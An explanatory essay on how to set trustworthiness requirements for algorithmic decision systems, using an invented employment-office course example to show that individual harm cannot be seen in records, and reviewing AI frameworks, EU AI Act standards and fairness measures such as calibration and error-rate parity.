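# Trustworthiness requirements for algorithmic decisions, and whether harmlessness can be one of them

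## What an algorithmic decision does to a person, with an example

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people, whether or not a human signs them off. In the mildest cases, the software only advises. For example, an employment office's software shows a caseworker a score for each client, and the caseworker is free to ignore it. In the most extreme cases, the software rejects an application for a benefit and no official ever opens the file. Many systems fall between the two. A formal right to overrule the software doesn't establish how much it influences decisions, since a caseworker with five minutes per client may follow the score almost every time.

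Governments, standards bodies and researchers want algorithmic decision systems to be trustworthy, meaning that they deserve people's trust. Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and people can trust a bad system because its letters are polite or distrust a good one because it once turned down a relative.

The usual requirements for algorithmic decisions are fairness, diversity, explainability, accountability and safety. The old medical rule "do no harm" could be added to them. How simple it would be to apply depends on what a decision does to the person it affects, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

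### Current uses

Employment offices are one common setting for algorithmic decisions. In a spring 2025 survey by the PES Network, which links Europe's public employment services, 19 of 32 members said they used AI to improve their services.

Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private firms, which the government invited to use AI, review requests for more than a dozen procedures before Medicare will pay. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a human clinician must review every denial, so denials are not fully automated.

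Algorithms also recommend where to settle refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that access to such recommendations raised the share of cases in which an adult held one job for at least six months, by 9.6 percentage points in the post-COVID cohorts. Judges in American criminal courts have received algorithmic recommendations at a defendant's first hearing. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) cites a field experiment on how these recommendations changed the judges' decisions.

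Of these four facts, only the one about refugees describes how the software affected the lives of the people concerned. The other three are about who uses it, who has to check it, and what officials did with it.

### Prediction, decision and effect

A prediction is about what will happen to someone, for example, that a jobseeker will probably still be out of work in a year. Employment services call making such predictions statistical profiling, which the OECD working paper *Statistical profiling in public employment services* describes as using statistical models to predict how likely a jobseeker is to become long-term unemployed. German law sets the threshold for long-term unemployment at one year, and about 15% of the unemployment spells in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) exceeded it.

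A decision is what the office then does, such as giving someone a place on a course. The decision rule, which technical papers call a policy, maps what the office knows about a person to what it does with that person. It can be as crude as "a course for everybody who has been out of work for a year".

The effect of a decision is the difference it makes compared with a baseline, an alternative that somebody has to name. For example, a jobseeker who finds work after a course might have found it without the course.

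A system can easily handle the prediction well and leave out the effect altogether. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) writes the goal of profiling in Germany as *u(y, a) = a × 1{y ≥ t}*, where *y* is the length of a person's unemployment and *t* is the threshold for counting as long-term. The term *a* is 1 if the person gets a place and 0 if not, and *1{y ≥ t}* is 1 if *y* is at least *t* and 0 otherwise. The office therefore scores a point for every place that goes to someone who really is long-term unemployed, but no term in the formula represents what the place does for that person.

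An invented case, the training example, illustrates the gap with numbers. An employment office has 1,000 registered jobseekers and can give each either ordinary counselling, which is the baseline, or an intensive course. The jobseekers belong to groups A and B, which could be any two groups whose treatment a regulator might want to compare. Within each group, half lost their jobs recently and half have been out of work for a long time. The table shows how many are in work after six months.

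| Cell | Jobseekers | In work without the course | In work with the course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-recent | 250 | 150 (60%) | 175 (70%) | +25 |
| A-long-term | 250 | 50 (20%) | 125 (50%) | +75 |
| B-recent | 250 | 125 (50%) | 150 (60%) | +25 |
| B-long-term | 250 | 25 (10%) | 75 (30%) | +50 |
| All | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 525 (52.5%) | +175 |

After six months, 350 people are in work if nobody takes the course, and 525 are if everyone does. The average effect is the mean outcome with the course minus the mean outcome under the baseline. It is 17.5 percentage points over the whole population and positive in every cell.

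Now suppose the office can pay for only 250 places. If it ranks people by their risk of staying out of work, all the places go to B-long-term, where 90% would otherwise have no job. That puts 50 more people in work, 400 in total. If it ranks them by how much the course improves their chances of work, the places go to A-long-term and the total is 425. A more accurate forecast of who will stay out of work would not close the gap of 25, because the forecast is already right but doesn't measure how much the course helps. The office might still prefer to serve B-long-term because it thinks the people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim to help. That is a respectable position, but it depends on a view about what the office owes to whom, which data on unemployment can't settle.

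Real employment offices don't seem to choose people by how much a programme would help them either. In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) used the records of about 60,000 people to compare participants in training for the unemployed in Flanders with similar people who had not taken part. The jobseekers whom caseworkers picked for a programme gained no more from it than the average jobseeker would have, although the gains varied considerably between different kinds of people. In a simulation that kept the number of places fixed but assigned them by estimated gain, time in work over the following 30 months rose by nearly 20%.

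### The outcome that nobody sees

The effects described so far are averages over 250 people or more, but the rule "do no harm" is usually about individuals.

Mara is an invented jobseeker in the A-recent cell. The office sends her on the course, and six months later she has no job. Before the office decided, there were two ways her next six months could go, one with the course and one with ordinary counselling. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. In the terms of *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026), the outcome with the course becomes factual once she starts it, and the outcome with counselling stays counterfactual. We cannot observe whether the course left her without a job, because nobody can run the same six months again with counselling. If asked, she may remember an interview she missed because of a class, but she cannot know whether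 she would have got the job.

When the decision and the outcome are both yes or no, there are exactly four response types. The course helps people who would have a job with it but not without it. It harms people who would have a job without it but not with it. The other two types are people who would have a job either way and people who would have no job either way.

A person's result always rules out two of the four types and leaves two open. Mara took the course and has no job, so either the course harmed her or she is badly off either way. If she had found a job, she would be either helped or well off either way. Likewise, if someone got counselling and found work, either they are well off either way or the course would have harmed them.

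Averages don't fill the gap. People who are well off or badly off either way add nothing to the average effect, which is therefore the share of people helped minus the share harmed. In Mara's cell the effect is 10 points. Ten minus nothing is 10, and so is 30 minus 20. Both of the following mixes fit the figures for her cell exactly, if everyone in it takes the course:

| Response type | Mix without harm | Mix with harm |
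|---|---|---|
| Helped | 25 | 75 |
| Harmed | 0 | 50 |
| Well off either way | 150 | 100 |
| Badly off either way | 75 | 25 |
| *In work without the course* | *150* | *150* |
| *In work with the course* | *175* | *175* |

In the mix without harm, Mara would have been out of work anyway. In the mix with harm, 50 of the 75 people who are out of work after the course would have had a job without it, so there is a two in three chance that the course is why Mara has no job. The office's records are the same in both cases.

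Even a randomised experiment cannot tell the mixes apart. Suppose the office draws lots in Mara's cell, sends half to the course and counsels the rest. It finds that about 70% of the first half and about 60% of the second are in work. A trial with a million people would only estimate the same two percentages more precisely. Wu and Wang explain that randomisation reveals how each potential outcome is distributed across the population, but not how the two outcomes are paired in the same person. The two percentages therefore put bounds on how many people the course can have harmed, but do not determine the exact number.

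A decision rule can therefore do well by the usual standard and still leave many people worse off. Jin and Egami give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A rule that maximises the average outcome would treat the whole group. Someone who cares only about the total may see nothing wrong with that, but anyone who wants a no-harm requirement has to care about the 40%, and normally can't identify who they are.

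The dispute over the Medicare pilot has the same gap. Cohen (2026) wrote *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the campaign group that sued for the records, and reads them as evidence of widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson points out that the government's letters to the contractors do not show how individual patients fared. Both can be right, because a late decision is a fact about the process, and calling it a harm to a particular patient also requires knowing how that patient would have done with a prompt answer.

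All of this assumes that Mara's outcomes depend on her own course and not on who else attends one. If graduates of the course take vacancies that other jobseekers would have filled, the course can hurt people who did not attend it. Cockx and colleagues set this possibility aside because the Flemish programmes are small compared with the labour force. An office that sent all 1,000 of its jobseekers on a course in a small town could not set it aside for that reason.

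### How a course can cost someone a job

Free training can leave people without work because people on a course search less for jobs. Labour economists call this the lock-in effect, and it is well documented. IZA World of Labor's *How to minimize lock-in effects of programs for unemployed workers* lists several reasons for it. Participants have less time to look for jobs. Caseworkers often stop placing them and relax the search requirements while the programme runs. If the course ends with a certificate, it also makes sense for participants to stay until they get it.

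In the Flemish study, the longer vocational courses lasted about seven months on average. Two months in, participants were up to 18 percentage points less likely to be in work than they would have been with no programme. Their chance of being in work stayed lower until about a year after the start, and settled at around 15 points higher after some 20 months. With the shorter courses, the loss was at most 8 points and was over after four months. A negative average effect sets a minimum on how many people are worse off at that moment. If employment is 18 points down, at least 18 people in every 100 are without a job they would otherwise have had. This assumes the study's comparison is sound, since it had no random assignment and relied on detailed work histories to find comparable people. A later positive average does not show that nobody is worse off.

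Lock-in most harms people who would have found work soon anyway. Cockx and colleagues found this in Flanders, and IZA World of Labor cites a study in which the loss for people with good prospects was up to twice as large as for people with considerably worse ones. In the training example, this suggests that lock-in would most harm people like Mara, who is in the cell where 60% find work without the course. That is some reason to take the mix with harm seriously, but it doesn't prove that this mix is the real one.

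The loss is not always made up later, either. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, followed unemployed people in Switzerland for three years. Among citizens and permanent residents, training courses such as language or computer classes reduced participants' time in work by an average of 2.01 months over the whole period, and by the third year the effect was about zero. The training example is much milder than that. The researchers also estimated effects for narrowly defined groups, and for every type of programme they found some groups that gained and some that lost. These estimates have wide margins of error, and even the most detailed is an average over people with the same characteristics on file. Mara could learn from it how people like her tend to fare, but not what the course did to her.

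The same person can count as harmed by a decision at one time and as helped by it later. Six months after the start, the short Flemish courses already showed a gain and the long ones still showed a loss, but after two years both showed gains of about the same size. The training example defines the outcome as being in work after six months, so every statement about harm in it depends on that choice, as well as on the choice of baseline, which is disputed.

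The choice of outcome can hide a loss, just as the choice of date can. Arendt and Bolvig (2026), in *Stepping stone or Exit Path*, report a randomised trial of a programme that gave disadvantaged unemployed people on-the-job training and a few paid hours a week. The programme moved participants into part-time work faster, as intended. It also permanently raised the share of the most disadvantaged who ended up on a disability pension, perhaps because the training produced information about how employable they were, which then informed decisions on their pensions. An office that counted only part-time jobs would have recorded a success. The pension may well have been a loss for someone who could still have worked, but for someone too ill to work it may have been the programme's best result.

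## Drawing up the list of requirements

Suppose the employment office wants software that recommends who goes on the intensive course, and an official has to write the requirements for it. The official could quickly copy one of the dozens of lists that governments, companies and researchers have published of what makes an AI system trustworthy. These lists look alike. "Do no harm" tends to appear among the general principles at the top, but to drop out or change its meaning in the requirements that somebody has to check.

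### The published lists

A drafter in Europe would probably begin with the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The European Commission set up this independent group in June 2018. In April 2019, the group named seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It tested a checklist for them in the second half of 2019, held fifty interviews with companies, and published the final version in July 2020 under the same seven headings.

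The main American list is in the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023 and names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which organisations can adopt voluntarily. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in May 2024.

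Researchers have also tried to merge the lists. In *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 papers and arrived at six requirements.

| What a drafter might ask for | High-Level Expert Group on AI | NIST | OECD | Kowald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Within human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination |
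| Explanation and disclosure | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Robustness, security and safety | No item of its own |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Robustness and accuracy; privacy and security |
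| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Within human rights and democratic values | Privacy and security |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No item of its own | Within human rights and democratic values | Human agency and oversight |
| Good of society and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No item of its own | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No item of its own |
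| Not harming people | A principle above the list | No item of its own | No item of its own | A principle above the list |

### Similar headings, different demands

The EU group puts diversity, non-discrimination and fairness under one heading, which its checklist divides into avoiding unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, and stakeholder participation. Diversity there mostly means that people with different abilities can use the system and that the people it affects have a say in it. No part of the heading requires the 250 people on the course to be a varied group, so a drafter who wants that has to add it.

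Transparency covers at least two demands. One is disclosure, for example a letter telling Mara that software recommended the course for her. The other is explanation, which would tell her what in her file led to the recommendation. An office can easily disclose that it used software and still fail to explain the result. The High-Level Expert Group on AI separates communication from explainability and adds traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system did. It also asks about disclosure under human agency, so an office that works through the checklist will answer nearly the same question twice. In NIST's framework, transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability is about how the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about why it reached that decision and what the result means for the user.

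Software cannot be accountable. It can keep a log, but only a person or an organisation can answer for a decision, pay compensation or lose a contract. The OECD principle therefore applies to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who build or run a system. In a contract, "the system shall be accountable" binds nobody, so the clause has to name the parties and their duties, for example "the supplier shall keep the logs for five years and the office shall answer appeals within a month".

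Counting how often each requirement appears in existing frameworks is of limited help in drawing up the list. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reviewed 32 policy frameworks that governments, companies, unions and campaign groups published between 2016 and 2019. Auditability, meaning that outsiders can inspect and challenge a system, appears in 31 of them, fairness in 30, explainability in 29 and safety in 28. A drafter who leaves one of these out will have to explain why, but the counts show only that a framework touches on a subject. The researchers also say that their way of sorting policy goals into four technical properties is open to debate.

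The frameworks also agree less than the counts suggest. Toreini and colleagues cite a review by Whittlestone and others, which found that frameworks define the same quality in conflicting ways and often fail to account for how one goal affects another. For instance, checking for discrimination can expose private data.

Researchers have studied some requirements more than others. Of the 183 papers in Kowald and colleagues' review, 47 are about transparency and explainability, 37 about privacy and security, 35 about fairness, 23 about accountability, 21 about robustness and accuracy, and 20 about human agency and oversight. The reviewers selected these papers to map the field, so the counts only roughly indicate how much research each requirement has received. Still, a drafter can expect to find more ready-made methods for explaining a decision than for overseeing one.

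### What becomes of harm

The 2019 guidelines base their seven requirements on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Kowald and colleagues find the same four principles in the wider literature, but list six requirements. Three of the principles clearly correspond to one requirement each. Autonomy corresponds to human agency and oversight, explicability to transparency, and fairness to the requirement of the same name. Kowald and colleagues divide prevention of harm among robustness and accuracy, privacy and security, and accountability. They also count safety as part of that principle, but leave it off their list because they think it underpins all six requirements.

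Ethics codes often call harmlessness "non-maleficence", a term from medical ethics for the duty not to inflict harm. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found non-maleficence in 60, transparency in 73, and justice and fairness in 68.

The two names differ slightly in meaning, because preventing harm can require more than not inflicting it. In the training example, 650 of the 1,000 jobseekers are out of work after six months if nobody takes the course. An office that has to prevent harm, and regards joblessness as a harm, therefore has a reason to send as many people on the course as it can afford. But a duty not to inflict harm gives the office a reason to hesitate over people like Mara, who might have found work with counselling alone. The two duties can lead to opposite decisions in Mara's cell, so a drafter who copies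 either phrase is choosing between them.

Further down the lists, harm is mostly covered under safety, which usually means that a system doesn't break. Toreini and colleagues define safety technologies as those that keep a system operating as intended despite accidental failures and attackers. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks general safety questions about design faults, technical faults, misuse and back-up systems, and in its introduction to that part of the checklist it writes of minimising "unintentional and unexpected harm". Kowald and colleagues illustrate the prevention of harm with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 because its software did not detect the person on the road.

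In Mara's case, the course can do harm even if no part of the system malfunctions. The software could have the right data, face no attack, and rank people exactly as its designers intended, and the caseworker could agree with the result. If the mix with harm is the true one, the course would still keep 50 people in Mara's cell from getting a job. Given the lock-in effect, this harm wouldn't be unexpected. The office could answer every general safety question well and never learn about these 50 people.

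A requirement about safety also tends to leave out a baseline for comparison. If a robot arm injures a worker, we can recognize the harm without asking what another arm would have done. But the harm of a decision lies in its difference from another decision, so a requirement about that harm has to include a baseline. Drafters who have accidents in mind have no reason to add one.

Some lists omit even safety. Four of the frameworks surveyed by Toreini and colleagues leave it out, including the principles that Singapore's monetary authority wrote for AI in finance. The omission is understandable, since a loan decision can't physically injure anyone, but a refused loan can leave someone much worse off. If safety is the only requirement that covers harm, a list for finance or employment may not cover harm at all.

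The narrower word has some merit, because engineers know how to test for faults but cannot test whether a system prevents harm until someone has defined harm. One of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's questions does go further than the rest. Under human oversight, the group asks whether the organisation has "detection and response mechanisms for undesirable adverse effects" on users and on the people concerned. Lost jobs would surely count as adverse effects. However, an office can answer yes if it has any such mechanism, even one that relies on its employment records. That mechanism would detect nothing, because nobody can use those records to tell the mix with harm from the mix without it.

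For these reasons, a drafter would do well to list harm from correctly working decisions separately from safety. Deciding what to require about such harm is much harder.

### What the public wants

General surveys of the people the list is supposed to protect are of limited use in drawing it up. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought that regulation was necessary. This is a good argument for having requirements, but it doesn't help much in choosing among them. General surveys also don't make respondents choose between requirements, so someone who rates fairness, explanations and safety one after the other can call each of them very important.

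Experiments that make people give up some of one property to get more of another are more informative. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with about 2,500 participants. Participants wanted AI decisions to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the decision was about who gets a scarce resource. But when they had to give up accuracy to get interpretability, they preferred accuracy, even in those situations. Allocating 250 places on a course among 1,000 jobseekers is one such situation.

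These choices were hypothetical, and someone who has just lost a place on a course may feel differently about explanations. The result is still a reason to list accuracy explicitly, since it is often treated as part of robustness. The requirement needs careful wording, because participants who ask for an accurate system probably want one that makes the right decision, and an accurate forecast of who will stay out of work does not guarantee that.

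### How a list becomes law

None of the lists so far is legally binding. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turns part of their content into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes recruitment and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. Software that allocates places on a public training course would probably fall under it.

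However, the Act does not cover every algorithmic decision system. Under its definition, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. Kowald and colleagues read this as broad enough to include simple statistical models. A rule that officials wrote by hand, such as "a course for everybody who has been out of work for a year", falls outside the definition even if a computer applies it, although people can lose jobs because of such a rule just as they can because of a learned one.

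Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An employment office that builds its own software is therefore a provider as well as a user. According to the trade publication TechRound, before a high-risk system goes into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment that covers risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also run a quality management system and enter the high-risk system in a public EU database.

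The seven requirements of 2019 are recognisable in the EU's AI Act, but in a different form. Human oversight and transparency have their own articles, while fairness is covered mainly by the rules on data, which require providers to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Societal and environmental well-being also has no article among the technical requirements, and harm is addressed through risk management.

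These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and its providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the employment office introduces its software in 2027 and does not significantly change its design, a jobseeker may have to wait until August 2030 for the full protection of the Act.

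The European Parliament and Council give late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Ombudsman explains that, since 1985, EU product laws have often set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards from European standards bodies, reviews them, and cites those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the European Commission, that the authorities have to prove that the system breaks the law. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

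In May 2023, the Commission asked the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) records that the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

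By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one of the standards. The table combines the July 2026 status list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) with later dates from Digital Policy Alert and from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité is Luxembourg's standards portal, Digital Policy Alert tracks regulation, and DIN is the German standards body.

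| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; applicable as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German consultation from 11 September to 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
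| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development in July 2026 |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. Consultation on the risk management draft is open until mid-November, so the target of late 2026 looks hard to meet. Delay alone may not satisfy the Act's critics. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

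### Can a system fail the list?

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that such lists are too vague for any system to fail. The checklist from the High-Level Expert Group on AI gives this complaint some support. It is a self-assessment from which organisations may pick the elements they consider relevant, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Many of the questions begin with "Did you put in place", and an office can truthfully answer yes even if the procedure it set up doesn't work.

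In the training example, ranking people by risk gives all 250 places to group B, and ranking them by how much the course helps gives all 250 to group A. Suppose the office tests both rules for bias, writes down its reasons and lets both groups comment on the plans. It can then give the same answers to the fairness questions about these procedures for both rules, although the rules make opposite decisions about 500 people. A requirement that both rules satisfy equally well does little to constrain the office.

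The usual reply is that the list was always meant to be used with standards, which supply the tests. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, pressed for clear requirements. The reply is partly right, because an auditor can ask for the procedure, the name of the person responsible and the record of the last review, and a provider that has none of them fails.

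But a provider can run an excellent quality management system and still sell software that makes bad decisions, so the test for harm will have to come from the standard on risk management. The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It requires providers to set objective criteria for the risks they will accept, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

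Leaving the levels open is normal in product safety. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does the same, since no single number would suit both an insulin pump and a thermometer. Requiring providers to write down their own limits in advance also makes it possible to catch them breaking those limits, which a list of principles does not. The danger is that providers will choose limits they are sure to meet. Whether the final standard guards against that depends partly on who has a say in it. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, pressed for more openness about how these standards are developed, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

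Mara's loss may also not count as a harm under the draft. Six months without a job is not an injury, and an office that offered her a free course has not obviously interfered with her fundamental rights. A drafter who wants such losses to count should name them in the contract instead of relying on the standard.

Suppose the office does so and lets the course prevent at most 5% of the people in any cell from getting a job they would otherwise have had. This limit is precise, but an auditor with full access to the office's records could not tell whether the office had met it. The records fit both mixes for Mara's cell, and the course harms nobody in one mix and 20% of people, four times the limit, in the other.

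## Choosing and testing a fairness measure

Nobody can test whether a system is fair until somebody picks a measure, because there are several things to compare between groups, and a decision rule that does well on one comparison often does badly on another. Fairness may still be easier to check than harm, since the office's records show how many people in each group got a place but not who lost a job because of the course.

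| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Whom it protects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection parity | The share of people who get the decision | Members of a group that the office passes over | Decisions and group membership |
| Impact ratio | The same share, with some slack | The same people, but only against large gaps | Decisions and group membership |
| Equal error rates | The share of true cases missed and the share of other people wrongly flagged | People the system gets wrong | Flags, group membership and each person's outcome under the baseline |
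| Calibration | How often people with the same score turn out to be true cases | People whose scores would misstate their risk | Scores, group membership and each person's outcome under the baseline |
| Principal fairness | The chance of getting the decision among people of the same response type | People whom the decision would affect in the same way | Both potential outcomes of each person |

### Equal shares

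Selection parity requires the office to choose the same share of each group. With 250 places and 500 people in each group, that means 125 places for A and 125 for B. Ranking by risk and ranking by how much the course helps each give every place to one group, so neither satisfies parity. If the office instead takes 125 people from each long-term cell, about 412 people are in work after six months, compared with 425 when all the places go to A-long-term. Many people would accept about a dozen fewer jobs in exchange for parity.

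Selection parity doesn't determine who gets the places within a group. The office could give B's 125 places to B-recent, where the course raises employment by 10 points, instead of B-long-term, where the increase is 20 points. Parity would still hold, but B would get half as many extra jobs.

The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of discrimination that the employer may have to justify. If A gets 138 places and B gets 112, the ratio is 0.81 and the office passes, but it would fail if one more place moved from B to A. Some audit laws use the ratio because it needs little data, but the result depends on whether the office counts acceptances or rejections. If an office rejects 2% of A and 10% of B, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, although people in B are five times as likely to be rejected.

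The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978 and are now abandoning. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The government's personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines, effective 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its own interpretive rules, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. A drafter who wants the 0.8 threshold should therefore write it into the contract instead of citing the guidelines.

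### Equal errors and equal scores

Selection parity ignores whether the groups differ in need. Equal error rates and calibration take need into account because they compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the software flags jobseekers it predicts will still be out of work after six months of ordinary counselling. Equal error rates mean that it misses the same share of those who stay out of work in both groups, and wrongly flags the same share of those who find work. Calibration means that, among people given a 70% risk score, the same share stay out of work in group A as in group B, and likewise for every other score. The equivalent for a yes-or-no flag is predictive parity, which means that flags are right equally often in both groups.

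A calibrated score can be very crude. Software that gave everyone in A a risk of 60% and everyone in B a risk of 70% would be right on average about both groups. But an office that ranked people by this score would put B-recent ahead of A-long-term, even though half of B-recent find work without the course and only a fifth of A-long-term do.

The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both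 claims were correct. Of these defendants, 51% of the Black people and 39% of the white people reoffended. Because these rates differ, software that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the share of a group who are true cases, *c* the share of true cases that the flag catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. The flag then correctly picks out a share *pc* of the group. For every correct flag there are *(1 − v)/v* false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the share of people who are not true cases, *1 − p*, gives the false alarm rate:

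*false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c*

In the training example, 60% of group A and 70% of group B are still out of work after six months without the course. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people flagged are true cases, and the flag catches 60% of all true cases.

- In A, the false alarm rate is 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 22.5%.
- In B, it is 0.7/0.3 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 35%.

The software could close the gap in false alarm rates by missing more true cases in B, 61% instead of 40%. It could also close it by flagging fewer people in B who would find work anyway, but flags would then be right 86% of the time in B and 80% in A, so predictive parity would fail. More accurate flags would narrow the gap but not close it. If flags were right 95% of the time and still caught 60% of true cases, the false alarm rates would be about 4.7% in A and 7.4% in B.

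Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. Chouldechova credits Corbett-Davies and colleagues with the same conclusion about flags, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan with a version for risk scores. Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that the conflict arises when prediction is imperfect and the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of true cases. Both conditions hold in almost any real employment office.

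The mathematics doesn't determine which measure to give up. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently. The choice also depends on what the flag leads to. A false alarm in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. At the employment office, a false alarm gives a free course to someone who would have found work anyway, which may be harmless or may keep them out of a job through lock-in. A missed case there leaves out someone who needed help. I expect most drafters of a training programme to care more about missed cases, but that is a judgement about the programme, and they should record their reason for it.

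Both kinds of measure also become harder to test once the office acts on the flag. Suppose the software flags everyone in the two long-term cells. Without the course, 80% of people in A and 90% in B would be out of work, so the flags are mostly right. But if they all take the course, only 50% in A and 70% in B are out of work. An analyst who checked the flags against these records would wrongly conclude that half the flags in A were mistakes. Since the course works better in A, the software would also appear biased against A. To avoid this, the office needs outcomes from before the course existed, or from flagged people whom it assigned to counselling at random.

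### The same decision for the same response type

In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) proposed a measure that accounts for how a decision affects people. Principal fairness requires people of the same response type to have the same chance of getting the decision, whatever their group. In the training example, people whom the course would help must be as likely to get a place if they are in group A as if they are in group B, and the same applies to people whom it would harm. The measure therefore spreads harm evenly between the groups but doesn't limit how much harm is done.

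A system can satisfy principal fairness and fail all the statistical measures. In an invented example from Imai and Jiang with two groups of defendants, a judge detains 80% of those in each group who would commit a new crime whether detained or released, 20% of those who would not commit one either way, and half of everyone else. But one group has more people of the first type, so the judge detains 50% of that group and 44% of the other. Among those who do commit a new crime, the judge has detained 60% and 50%, respectively.

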